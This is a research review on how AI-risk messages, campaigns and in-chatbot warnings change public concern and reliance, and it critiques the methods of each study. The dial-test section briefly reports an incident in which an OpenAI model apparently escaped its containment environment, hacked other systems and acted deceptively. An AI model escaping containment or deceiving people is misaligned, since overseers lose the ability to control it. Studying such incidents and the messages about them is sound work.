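| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The one person who had heard nothing at all is not in the table. The fall among the experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance.

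People's average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority had little room to grow, but it rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Agreeing is easier than acting, however, and *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a British trial in which extinction was the least effective topic for making people willing to act.

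### Learning or persuasion

Kestin and Soares interpret the results as "belief updating", meaning that people revised their views based on what they had heard. Their main evidence is that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, with a correlation of 0.29. If the event had merely confused people, they would presumably have become less confident. But skilled persuasion can also make people more confident. Confidence is a sign of learning only if confident people are right more often, which can't be checked here because the correct answer is unknown. Fernandes and colleagues tested ChatGPT users on logic problems with known answers and found that they were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

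Confidence rose most, by 0.80 points, among people who had known only a little about the subject. Hearing one side of a dispute for an hour can raise confidence, whichever side it is. The event was not entirely one-sided, because Kestin put objections to Soares that he had collected beforehand, such as whether language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. But Kestin raised them as a moderator, rather than as an opponent who believed them. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* discusses a public debate in 2023 in which two AI researchers argued that AI was an existential threat and two others argued that it wasn't.

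The newcomers' estimates also fit poorly with the idea that they learned. Before the event, people's estimates were not significantly correlated with how much they knew about the arguments. If the newcomers had picked up what the well-read already knew, the two groups should have ended up with similar estimates. Instead, people who had known less tended to give higher estimates afterwards (a correlation of −0.25). Perhaps the well-read knew counterarguments that did not fit into an hour. Another possible explanation is that Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only at the end, when people strongly affected by the talk may have underrated how much they had known before.

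The newcomers moved in the wrong direction if other experts' estimates are the standard. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Kestin and Soares used as their model, the median answer to a similar question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Part of the gap may reflect differences between the surveys, since the 2023 survey did not tell people to assume unimpeded development and AI has advanced a lot since then. Soares would say that the researchers are wrong.

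The poll can't show how an ordinary audience would react. These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and they already put the risk at about 50%. Half of them are missing from the results, and those who were bored or annoyed may have been less likely to fill in the second poll.

Over a single hour, the lack of a comparison group matters less than the demand effect. The audience had just heard a man argue that AI would probably kill everyone. The poll's anonymity helps, but people can still want to give answers consistent with an evening they enjoyed.

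Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure. They also report that the data are 3,734 times more likely under their best-fitting hypothesis than under chance, but this ratio doesn't address either problem. For each of the 35 people who changed their answer, it compares an 83% chance of moving up, a figure taken from the results themselves, with a 50% chance. The ratio is good evidence that people tended to move up but no evidence about why, since a pure demand effect would produce exactly the same ratio.

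Soares was the speaker and an author of the book, and he wrote the study with Kestin, the moderator. These overlapping roles affect the paper's emphasis. Its summary gives the median of 70% and leaves out the mean. The overlap doesn't make the figures wrong, and the paper includes enough detail for others to check them. Nobody polled the audience again later, so the study can't show whether the change lasted.

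### Experts who read the arguments

AI researchers can follow the technical steps in these arguments, and many have never encountered them, so they might be the best audience. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) About two-thirds were academics, and 9% worked on AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name.

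Participants rated nine statements from 1 to 5, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They then read one of four texts, which the survey software picked at random and which took less than five minutes to read. The first was by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, on the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. The second was Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies. The third was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which didn't mention extinction or AI that outperforms people in general.

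Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase could have been due to chance. Field found similar reactions to Aschenbrenner's drama and the magazine article. If concern rises as much after an article with no argument about extinction, the argument probably isn't the cause. The Harvard study did not include a way to check this.

However, the result is weak evidence that the texts failed. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. A simple comparison of two groups that size would reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations. The study could have missed an effect as big as the one Hoes and Gilardi's headlines had on their much larger samples. Only about one in ten of the experts Field e-mailed took part, and those who dislike the whole subject may have ignored the invitation.

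Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Among participants who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the causation could run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about how to control it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship, so they would have both known the terms and shared the concern. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

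If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, these experts should have reacted like the newcomers at Harvard, 60% of whom moved up. They did not, but this may be only because they read for five minutes, while the newcomers had an hour with a practised speaker. The experts also had objections, however. One complained that a text offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extending a trend line because, by the same logic, transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest length that physics allows. Explaining instrumental convergence would not answer either objection.

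## Campaigns that start from present harms

Some campaigners who fear human extinction now think it is the wrong subject to open with. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have won headlines but no lasting public movement. They want campaigns to begin with lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They aim to mobilise people to sign petitions, contact politicians or protest. This differs from calibration, because a message can mobilise people whether or not it gives them an accurate view of the risk.

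### Three barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction is a poor opening for a campaign. First, people avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders cause anxiety, and people protect themselves by dismissing the message and clinging to what they already believe. Second, people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month is about 4,000 times larger after a year, but most people would guess far less, so a story in which AI systems quickly build better AI systems sounds absurd to them. Third, people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, such as the risk of losing a job, than with something nobody has experienced, such as an AI takeover.

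The researchers acknowledge that they are inferring all of this from work in other fields, not from experiments on AI. The first barrier also fits badly with their own evidence. Their clearest sign of public interest is a surge in Google searches for "AI suicide" in August 2025, when the press reported the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. A teenager's death is a powerful reminder of mortality, yet people looked for more information about it. The researchers also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing opinion and policy, and explain that many people at the time remembered bombed cities. This explanation addresses the third barrier but not the first, since the film would still have reminded its viewers of death.

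The evidence that extinction messages have failed is also thin. It is mainly the absence of a movement and the small number of searches for "AI extinction", and neither shows what would have happened without the warnings. The trend in concern is unclear too. Trippenbach and colleagues write that about 60% of people have remained concerned about losing control of AI, whereas *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says the Seismic Foundation found that this concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

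A better message may not be enough, because other obstacles may matter more. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, argues in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that a movement needs five ingredients, of which grievance is only one, and that local fights over AI have not yet connected with each other.

### What people say would move them

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, and 69% of parents worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from the survey that people care about AI mainly as part of other problems.

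The researchers also used the survey to identify groups that seemed easiest to mobilise, and they recommend two. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI eagerly and fear for their own jobs, as the theory would predict. The "World Guardians" feel fairly safe at work but worry about future generations and AI in warfare, so a message about the wider world might work better for them than one about their own lives.

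An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, which each showed four random messages and asked which would make them most likely to act and which least likely. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk came last.

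Making people choose between messages prevents them from calling every one excellent, but it only ranks the 18 messages and doesn't show how powerful any of them is. Everyone in the test saw messages, so there is no comparison group to show whether any message made people more likely to act. The test also relies on people knowing what would move them.

The ranking also doesn't simply put present harms above future ones. Mental health, which the researchers want campaigns to start with, scored lower than weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score, but even without it the theme was only average. Jobs ranked first, but people in the focus groups rarely connected job loss with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

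Social Change Lab ran a trial better suited to measuring effects. In the Manifund funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group planned to show different harms to different people and compare what they were willing to do. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the results from 3,467 British adults in March 2026. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, jobs scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act.

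The extinction message came last in both tests. A different message came first in each, partly because Trippenbach and colleagues tested no environmental message. American protests fit the British result, since over 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data centres by 2026. But the same post acknowledges that these groups are defending their water supplies, power bills and landscapes, so someone could take part in a successful campaign without learning anything about AI's other risks.

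The post also compares a London march of about 300 people in February 2026 with a petition against one data centre, signed by over 1,800 people in a small Pennsylvania town. It treats the difference as evidence that warnings about extinction fail to mobilise people. But signing a petition is much easier than marching, and *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the march had a second organiser, Pull the Plug, which campaigns on AI's existing harms. The two groups turned out in equal numbers, so the low attendance is as much evidence against campaigning on present harms as against campaigning on extinction.

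### The dial tests

A campaign could also open with present harms and work up to catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that does this. Engagious is an American research company that also helps run monthly focus groups with swing voters (Sago, *Swing Voters Project, August 2025*, 2025). In a dial test, people listen to a speech and turn a dial or move a slider up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Software continuously averages their positions, so researchers can see which sentence made the ratings fall and ask people about it afterwards.

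Engagious ran tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July 2026, and again on 13 and 20 August. The resulting script starts with current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It then covers emerging problems, followed by future ones, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, or AI itself threatens humanity. The script ends with six remedies, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of incidents and a "kill switch" for a crisis.

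In July the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps conservatives were more suspicious of businessmen who sell a product they call a danger to humanity.

The August script replaced the three men with a recent incident named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Engagious, an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible, and Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable".

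The summary doesn't name a sponsor, and it contains no dial scores or group sizes, so readers can't judge how large "sizable" is. Even with those figures, the two rounds could not show that the incident made the difference. Different people took part in August, and in a focus group a few confident speakers can sway the rest. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe about themselves, with the argument that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. To isolate the effect of the incident, researchers would need to randomly assign people to scripts that differed only in the passage about it.

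In the July round, participants supported all six remedies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. A campaign that only wants support for those policies may therefore not need to warn people about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script about AI, and participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. This is weak evidence of how the safety script would fare against a motivated opponent, since an AI company could presumably pay for a more convincing speech.

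### Whether nearness creates concern

A harm can be near in time or close to a person's own life. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of nearness in time by randomly assigning 2,440 American adults to a comparison group or to one of three short texts. Each text described experts' predictions that AI could replace workers in jobs from software engineering to nursing. The texts differed only in whether they said this AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060.

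UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that nearer dates generally did not increase worry about job loss. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining funds. Together, the three texts raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change policy preferences. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 text significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found a distant date more believable.

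These null results make a moderate effect of nearness in time unlikely, though there could still be a very small one. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 SD between two groups. The same texts might work differently now that 2026 has come and more people have seen what AI can do in their own jobs.

This counts against the idea that a campaign can create demand for policies simply by bringing the date forward. It is weaker evidence against Trippenbach and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with personal nearness. Knowing when AI might replace nurses doesn't help a nurse picture the change on her own ward. An experiment by Anelli and colleagues came closer to that by showing workers videos of a language model performing the main task of their own occupation. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial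 Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, report that the videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

### From worry to a signature

Battiston and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether a message about jobs leads people to act. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A comparison group read nothing, and everyone else read one of three statements by an invented politician. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. The balanced statement combined the two. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they themselves would sign one of three petitions with the same three positions.

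The table shows the changes from the comparison group in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Was willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention, which was already 64% in the comparison group, but it did not make people more willing to sign. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly after all three statements, even the optimistic one. Raising the subject may have been enough to cause that rise.

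Nearly 43% of the participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on Change.org. The polling company allowed the link only at the very end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures. By contrast, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that over a quarter of the people in Social Change Lab's trial signed a real petition. The ease of signing may therefore matter as much as the message, and the answers people gave in the Seismic message test may be weak evidence of what they would do.

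About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 people again and found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. In the meantime, the United States had held an election and the German government had fallen, which may have outweighed the effect of a few paragraphs by a fictional politician.

### Explainers, videos and films

Short explainers seem much more effective when readers rate the effect themselves. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson describes a pilot with 100 Americans, of whom 20 were his friends and family and 80 were paid volunteers. Each read one of four texts. The first listed experts' warnings, and the second explained how an AI system might take its goals too literally. The third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, but can't tell an honest candidate from a schemer.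 The fourth told a story about people gradually losing control of AI.

Reading and answering took three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, and he concludes that public concern is easy to influence.

The pilot can't support that conclusion. Wilson had no comparison group, and he asked people whether the text had changed their minds instead of measuring their views before and after. The answer options included three degrees of greater concern but only one of less. His friends and family presumably knew what he hoped to find. The story about losing control had the highest average shift (1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3), compared with 1.24 for the text on literal goals. But the differences between the four texts could easily be due to chance.

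*Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes an older test of articles and videos, based on ten surveys of 50 people each. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction was 13.5% before participants saw the material and 20.3% afterward. Videos raised awareness more than articles did. The researchers did not check how long the effect lasted. Participants also saw the material as part of a study, whereas people who choose such a video on YouTube may already be worried, so their estimates may change less.

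The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 have mostly published audience figures. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* describes videos against AI that regularly attract millions of views. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the cost per hour of viewing at $0.11 for one video and $0.39 for the other. People watched about a third of each on average, and the charity calls the value of an hour's viewing "genuinely uncertain". The poll by Kestin and Soares covers an evening with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, not the effect of reading the book.

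Campaigners could find out more at modest cost by advertising a film in a random half of a set of towns, then polling people in all the towns some weeks later. The poll would not mention the film until the end. This would measure the effect of the whole campaign, including its effect on people who saw the advertisement but not the film.

### Informing and manipulating

Trippenbach and colleagues come close to recommending campaigns that leave people mistaken about the risk. They explain that stories like Adam Raine's make such deaths seem more common than they may be, because of the availability heuristic. Yet they recommend vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be". A parent who had never considered the danger might notice it but greatly overestimate it.

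A campaign can leave things out without being manipulative, as a road-safety advertisement does when it shows one crash and none of the millions of journeys that end safely. Whether an omission is manipulative depends on whether the story is a good reason for the conclusion, and whether people would still accept the conclusion if they knew what was left out. Raine's death is a good reason to ask what chatbots do when a teenager mentions suicide, but a poor guide to how many teenagers are in danger. A campaign can tell his story honestly if it also gives the best estimate of that number, or admits that nobody has one.

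Campaigning on jobs in order to build concern about extinction could also mislead people about the campaign's purpose. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over present harms will produce safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which could also guard against catastrophe. Although they have published this plan and the present harms are real, a mother who signs a petition about chatbots and children probably hasn't read their paper, and she may think that fears of extinction are nonsense. Campaigners can avoid deceiving her by saying that they worry about both present harms and extinction, as the organisers of the London march did. Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that the public might be satisfied with age limits on chatbots, or that opponents might dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

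The incident in the August dial test is easier to defend. It was recent, most participants did not know about it, and it bears directly on whether people can contain AI systems. But it doesn't show that AI could wipe out humanity, and a horrified listener may not notice that. Social Change Lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, so campaigners have an incentive to provoke anger whether or not it helps people judge the risk.

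Sincere campaigners can mislead people too. One of Wilson's texts states that surveys generally find more concern about catastrophic risks among people who know more about AI, but in the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, the experts were less worried about such risks than the public. Any reader who became more worried because of that sentence did so for a bad reason, and the pilot counted the change as a success.

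Critics have accused documentaries of the same fault. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, hoped that *The AI Doc*, a 2026 film about AI's dangers and promise, would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for the climate or *The Social Dilemma* for social media. Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* treats the comparison as a warning, because its reviewer considers *The Social Dilemma* manipulative and dishonest. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* describes a scene in which Harris mentions friends in AI risk assessment who believe their children "won't see high school". The film also includes people who expect a utopia, but their views don't help viewers check such a belief.

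Researchers can also ask audiences whether they feel manipulated. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) did this with 1,800 people in the United Kingdom. Some considered political outreach that only informed, and others considered outreach that tried to persuade. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 4.32 that the outreach "tried to pressure me" and 3.23 that it threatened their freedom to choose. Such questions would miss manipulation that people don't notice, and an accurate warning can feel like pressure. A campaign about chatbots and children would therefore also need to ask parents how common they think the harm is and compare their answers with the best available figure.

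## Warnings and feedback inside chatbots

A warning inside a chatbot reaches people as they decide whether to believe an answer, rather than while they are reading the news, as a campaign does. Its effects are also easier to measure than a campaign's. Many of a chatbot's answers are plainly right or wrong, so researchers can check whether a warning improves people's decisions or only makes them warier.

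### Why less trust can mean worse decisions

Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. A sound decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. At first she accepts 72 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, so she makes 72 + 4 = 76 sound decisions. Then a warning appears on the screen, and she becomes more cautious about every answer, accepting 56 right ones and 12 wrong ones. She now makes 56 + 8 = 64 sound decisions. Her overreliance has fallen, but she rejects 16 more right answers to avoid four wrong ones.

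A discerning user would become careful mainly about the wrong answers. If she accepted 70 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and rejected the other 12 wrong ones, she would make 70 + 12 = 82 sound decisions.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Sound decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 72 | 16 | 76 |
| After the warning | 56 | 12 | 64 |
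| Discerning | 70 | 8 | 82 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |

In the last row, someone who believes every word does better than the first user, with or without the warning, and almost as well as the discerning one. This is awkward for anyone who designs warnings. The more accurate chatbots become, the harder it is to do better than blind acceptance on this measure.

The count treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they rarely are. A nurse who accepts a wrong dose may harm a patient, while one who rejects a right dose loses a few minutes looking it up. In this example, the warning is worth having if accepting a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as rejecting a right one (16 / 4), which is probably the case for doses but not for film recommendations.

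A questionnaire about trust can't show which row of the table a person is in. Trust influences reliance, but people also rely on a system to save time or effort, as *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out. Agreement isn't a good measure of reliance either, because someone who agrees with a chatbot may have held that view already. In many experiments, researchers therefore ask people for their own answer, show them the AI's advice and ask again. This works for multiple-choice questions but less well for ordinary use, where a reply can be partly right or argue both sides, and a chatbot may influence someone gradually over a long conversation.

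Relying too little on a chatbot is also a problem. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students who used ChatGPT on quiz problems, found that students ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong in 14.6% of cases. They followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in only about 4%. Part of the gap may reflect how often ChatGPT was right.

The balance between the two errors depends on the chatbot. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which correct AI advice made people about 25 percentage points more accurate and wrong advice made them about 15 points less accurate. If those effects held generally, the advice would help on average whenever it was right more than 37.5% of the time, since 25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625. Most people would gain from such a chatbot even though it would regularly mislead them.

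### The line at the bottom of the screen

The most common warning in chatbots is a short disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate designs in a randomised experiment with 400 Americans. Each participant answered two hard logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They then saw advice that GPT-4o had written in advance, some good and some bad, and answered again. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

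One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a closing reminder to verify it and adapt it to their own problem. For a third group, the researchers used red or pink to highlight the words the model had given a low probability, and told participants that the highlighting marked uncertainty. A fourth group got an "implicit answer", which argued for an option without naming it or set out a calculation without the final step, so they had to work out the recommendation themselves.

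The table covers the logic problems, and only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The last two columns apply the published rates to a chatbot that is right in half of these disagreements and to one that is right in 80%.

| Advice | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Sound decisions if half the advice is right | Sound decisions if 80% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
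| Plain | 66% | 44% | 55% | 62% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 64% | 68% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57% | 54% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting and implicit answers made people resist more of the wrong advice, but also seemed to make them follow less of the right advice, though the second change could be due to chance. With a chatbot that was right half the time, people would do slightly better than with no intervention, but with one that was right 80% of the time they would do worse, as in the invented example.

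The disclaimer's advantage in both columns may be due to chance. Bo and colleagues judged each design by the share of right advice followed divided by the share of wrong advice followed. This ratio was 1.17 for plain advice and 1.62 for the disclaimer, the only significant improvement. Chance alone would produce a rise that large about 4% of the time, and the researchers made 36 such comparisons, so one or two false positives would be unsurprising. Final scores on the logic problems did not differ significantly between the groups, and no design improved the ratio on the jars.

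The ratio can also mislead if a study reports nothing else. In the invented example, the user makes 12 fewer sound decisions after the warning, yet the ratio rises from 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.13 to 0.70 / 0.60 = 1.17, which would make the warning look modestly successful.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had decided well. On the logic problems, it rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than when they had chosen well. This resembles how ChatGPT users overestimated their own test scores. The disclaimer was the only design in which people who followed bad advice gained less confidence than those who followed good advice.

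The disclaimer told people to verify the advice, but the experiment asked them not to look anything up. If the disclaimer worked, it must have done so by making people think again, and they had already thought about the question because everyone had to answer alone first. Chatbot users who paste in a question and wait for the reply have no answer of their own to compare with it. They also see the same disclaimer every day, and Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes.

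Other research is less encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people handle false answers from AI and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one randomised trial, medical students took diagnostic advice from ChatGPT just as readily with its standard warning as without it. In another experiment, a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

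Blanchard and colleagues suggest that this happens because a person has to suspect an answer, check it, find the error and act on it, and a general warning helps only with the first step. Interventions that help with the later steps look more promising. In one experiment, links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete. In another, people caught more errors after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that having the AI ask users questions made them more likely to follow right suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones, while written explanations had little effect.

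People who are given tools to check a chatbot's answers may still check them poorly. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one of the available fact-checking tools, but those who trusted the chatbot more often skipped the outside sources and asked the same chatbot whether it had been right.

### Risk cards for health questions

The usual chatbot warning, "AI can make mistakes", doesn't specify which mistakes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested a fuller warning on 500 American adults, with health information as the subject. A comparison group of 116 saw only the usual warning at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card named a risk, explained it briefly, and gave an example conversation about health with a note on what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. In one example, a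 user mentions starting a family with a partner, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband. After five seconds, readers rated the card's importance and said whether they had known about the risk.

The researchers tested four versions of the cards. Some people read about the general risks of language models and others about risks specific to health. In each group, some also read about the mechanisms behind the risks, for example that a model generates text by probability and often can't trace where a statement came from. All 500 then clicked through the same five scripted conversations, on diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, and answered questions about trust.

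On a five-point scale, trust in AI for health information averaged 2.73 among people who read any of the cards and 3.13 in the comparison group (*d* = −0.45, margin of error −0.66 to −0.24). About 67% of the comparison group trusted AI more than the typical card reader did. The health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 SD more than the general ones, even though the general cards also used health examples. So the cards seem to work better when the risk itself, and not only the example, relates to the decision at hand.

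Explaining the mechanisms made less difference. Trust was 0.21 SD lower among people who read those cards, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main test (*P* = 0.07) and only just significant in a supplementary one (*P* = 0.046). This suggests that any effect is small and that the experiment was too small to establish whether there is one.

Zhou and colleagues had hoped the cards would also make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Confidence was slightly lower among card readers, at 3.85 against 3.97, but the gap could easily be chance. Their written comments suggest why the cards didn't raise confidence. Many resolved to be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. One participant concluded that AI was too unreliable to be useful unless people had "a structured way of using it". Some drew the wrong lesson, including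 one who took an example about privacy to mean that a chatbot could pull up a real person's medical records.

However, a rise in confidence isn't obviously good. Someone who was wrongly sure of her judgement and now doubts it has probably improved, but she would count as a failure on a scale that measures only gains in confidence.

This possibility matters because, in the comparison group, people who scored lowest on a two-question test of AI literacy trusted AI most and felt most confident about when to rely on it. The cards lowered trust most among low scorers, bringing them closer to the high scorers, and raised confidence only among high scorers. (Zhou and colleagues ran at least ten tests of this kind, and only the result for confidence would survive a strict correction for multiple tests.) The comparison group's pattern is the reverse of the one in the Tübingen surveys, where people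 who knew more about AI saw less risk in it. But trust in health advice isn't the same as perceived risk, and two questions can't measure much knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues describe the cards as a corrective for excessive trust. Their evidence is that less informed participants moved towards the better informed ones, but this shows a correction only if the better informed were right. Participants did not have to accept or reject an answer, so the study can't show whether those who read the cards moved towards the discerning user's 82 sound decisions or the warned user's 64. They also read the cards only once and answered the questions in the same sitting.

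The effect varied with what people wanted from the chatbot. Participants rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot and a search engine for each of five purposes. The cards shifted people away from the chatbot for medical questions (*d* = −0.29) and for help in living with a condition or impairment (−0.30). The shift for therapeutic support was nearly as large (−0.25) but narrowly missed significance. Preferences changed little for lifestyle advice and companionship, and companionship was the only purpose for which people preferred the chatbot regardless of what they had read. That preference is hardly surprising, since a search engine mainly provides links. A comparison with a friend or a helpline would have been more informative, because a lonely person who confides in a chatbot runs risks that have little to do with its factual accuracy.

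### Warnings that a chatbot may be trying to persuade

Whoever runs a chatbot can also tell it to mislead people. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning about this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning, a short paragraph, explained that language models sound confident but can make mistakes, that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that they may present only one side of an issue. The idea comes from research on advertising and persuasion, in which people resist persuasion more when they recognise it.

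Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, saw the warning or nothing, talked with a chatbot for at least three exchanges and gave their opinion again. The chatbot argued against their initial opinion, or in a random direction if that opinion was near the middle of the scale. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, using either facts or appeals to emotion. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. A third group in that experiment saw an extra sentence revealing which side the chatbot had instructions to take.

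Across both experiments, the warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by 48.1% (margin of error 36.8% to 59.5%). The general warning alone cut it by 45.9%. Revealing the chatbot's side made no significant difference. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points, and the specific warning, which revealed the chatbot's side, reduced it by 3.5. The margin of error on the gap between them is roughly three points either way, so revealing the chatbot's side could still make a warning considerably more effective.

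The figure of "about half" also depends on how one averages. Without a warning, opinions moved an average of 8.4 points towards the chatbot's side. The warnings reduced that movement by 2.1 points, or a quarter. The two results probably differ because the calculations weight issues differently, and the percentage cut was larger on issues where there was less persuasion to prevent. The warnings clearly worked on either measure, but a reader who remembers the headline figure may expect too much of them against a very persuasive chatbot.

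In contrast to the health cards result, general trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be chance. Orchinik and Rand conclude that the warning protected people against political persuasion without reducing their general trust in AI. This is encouraging evidence that a warning can have a narrow effect, but it doesn't show that users became more discerning. Everyone who saw the warning talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them, so the experiments can't show whether warned users would also resist a fair summary.

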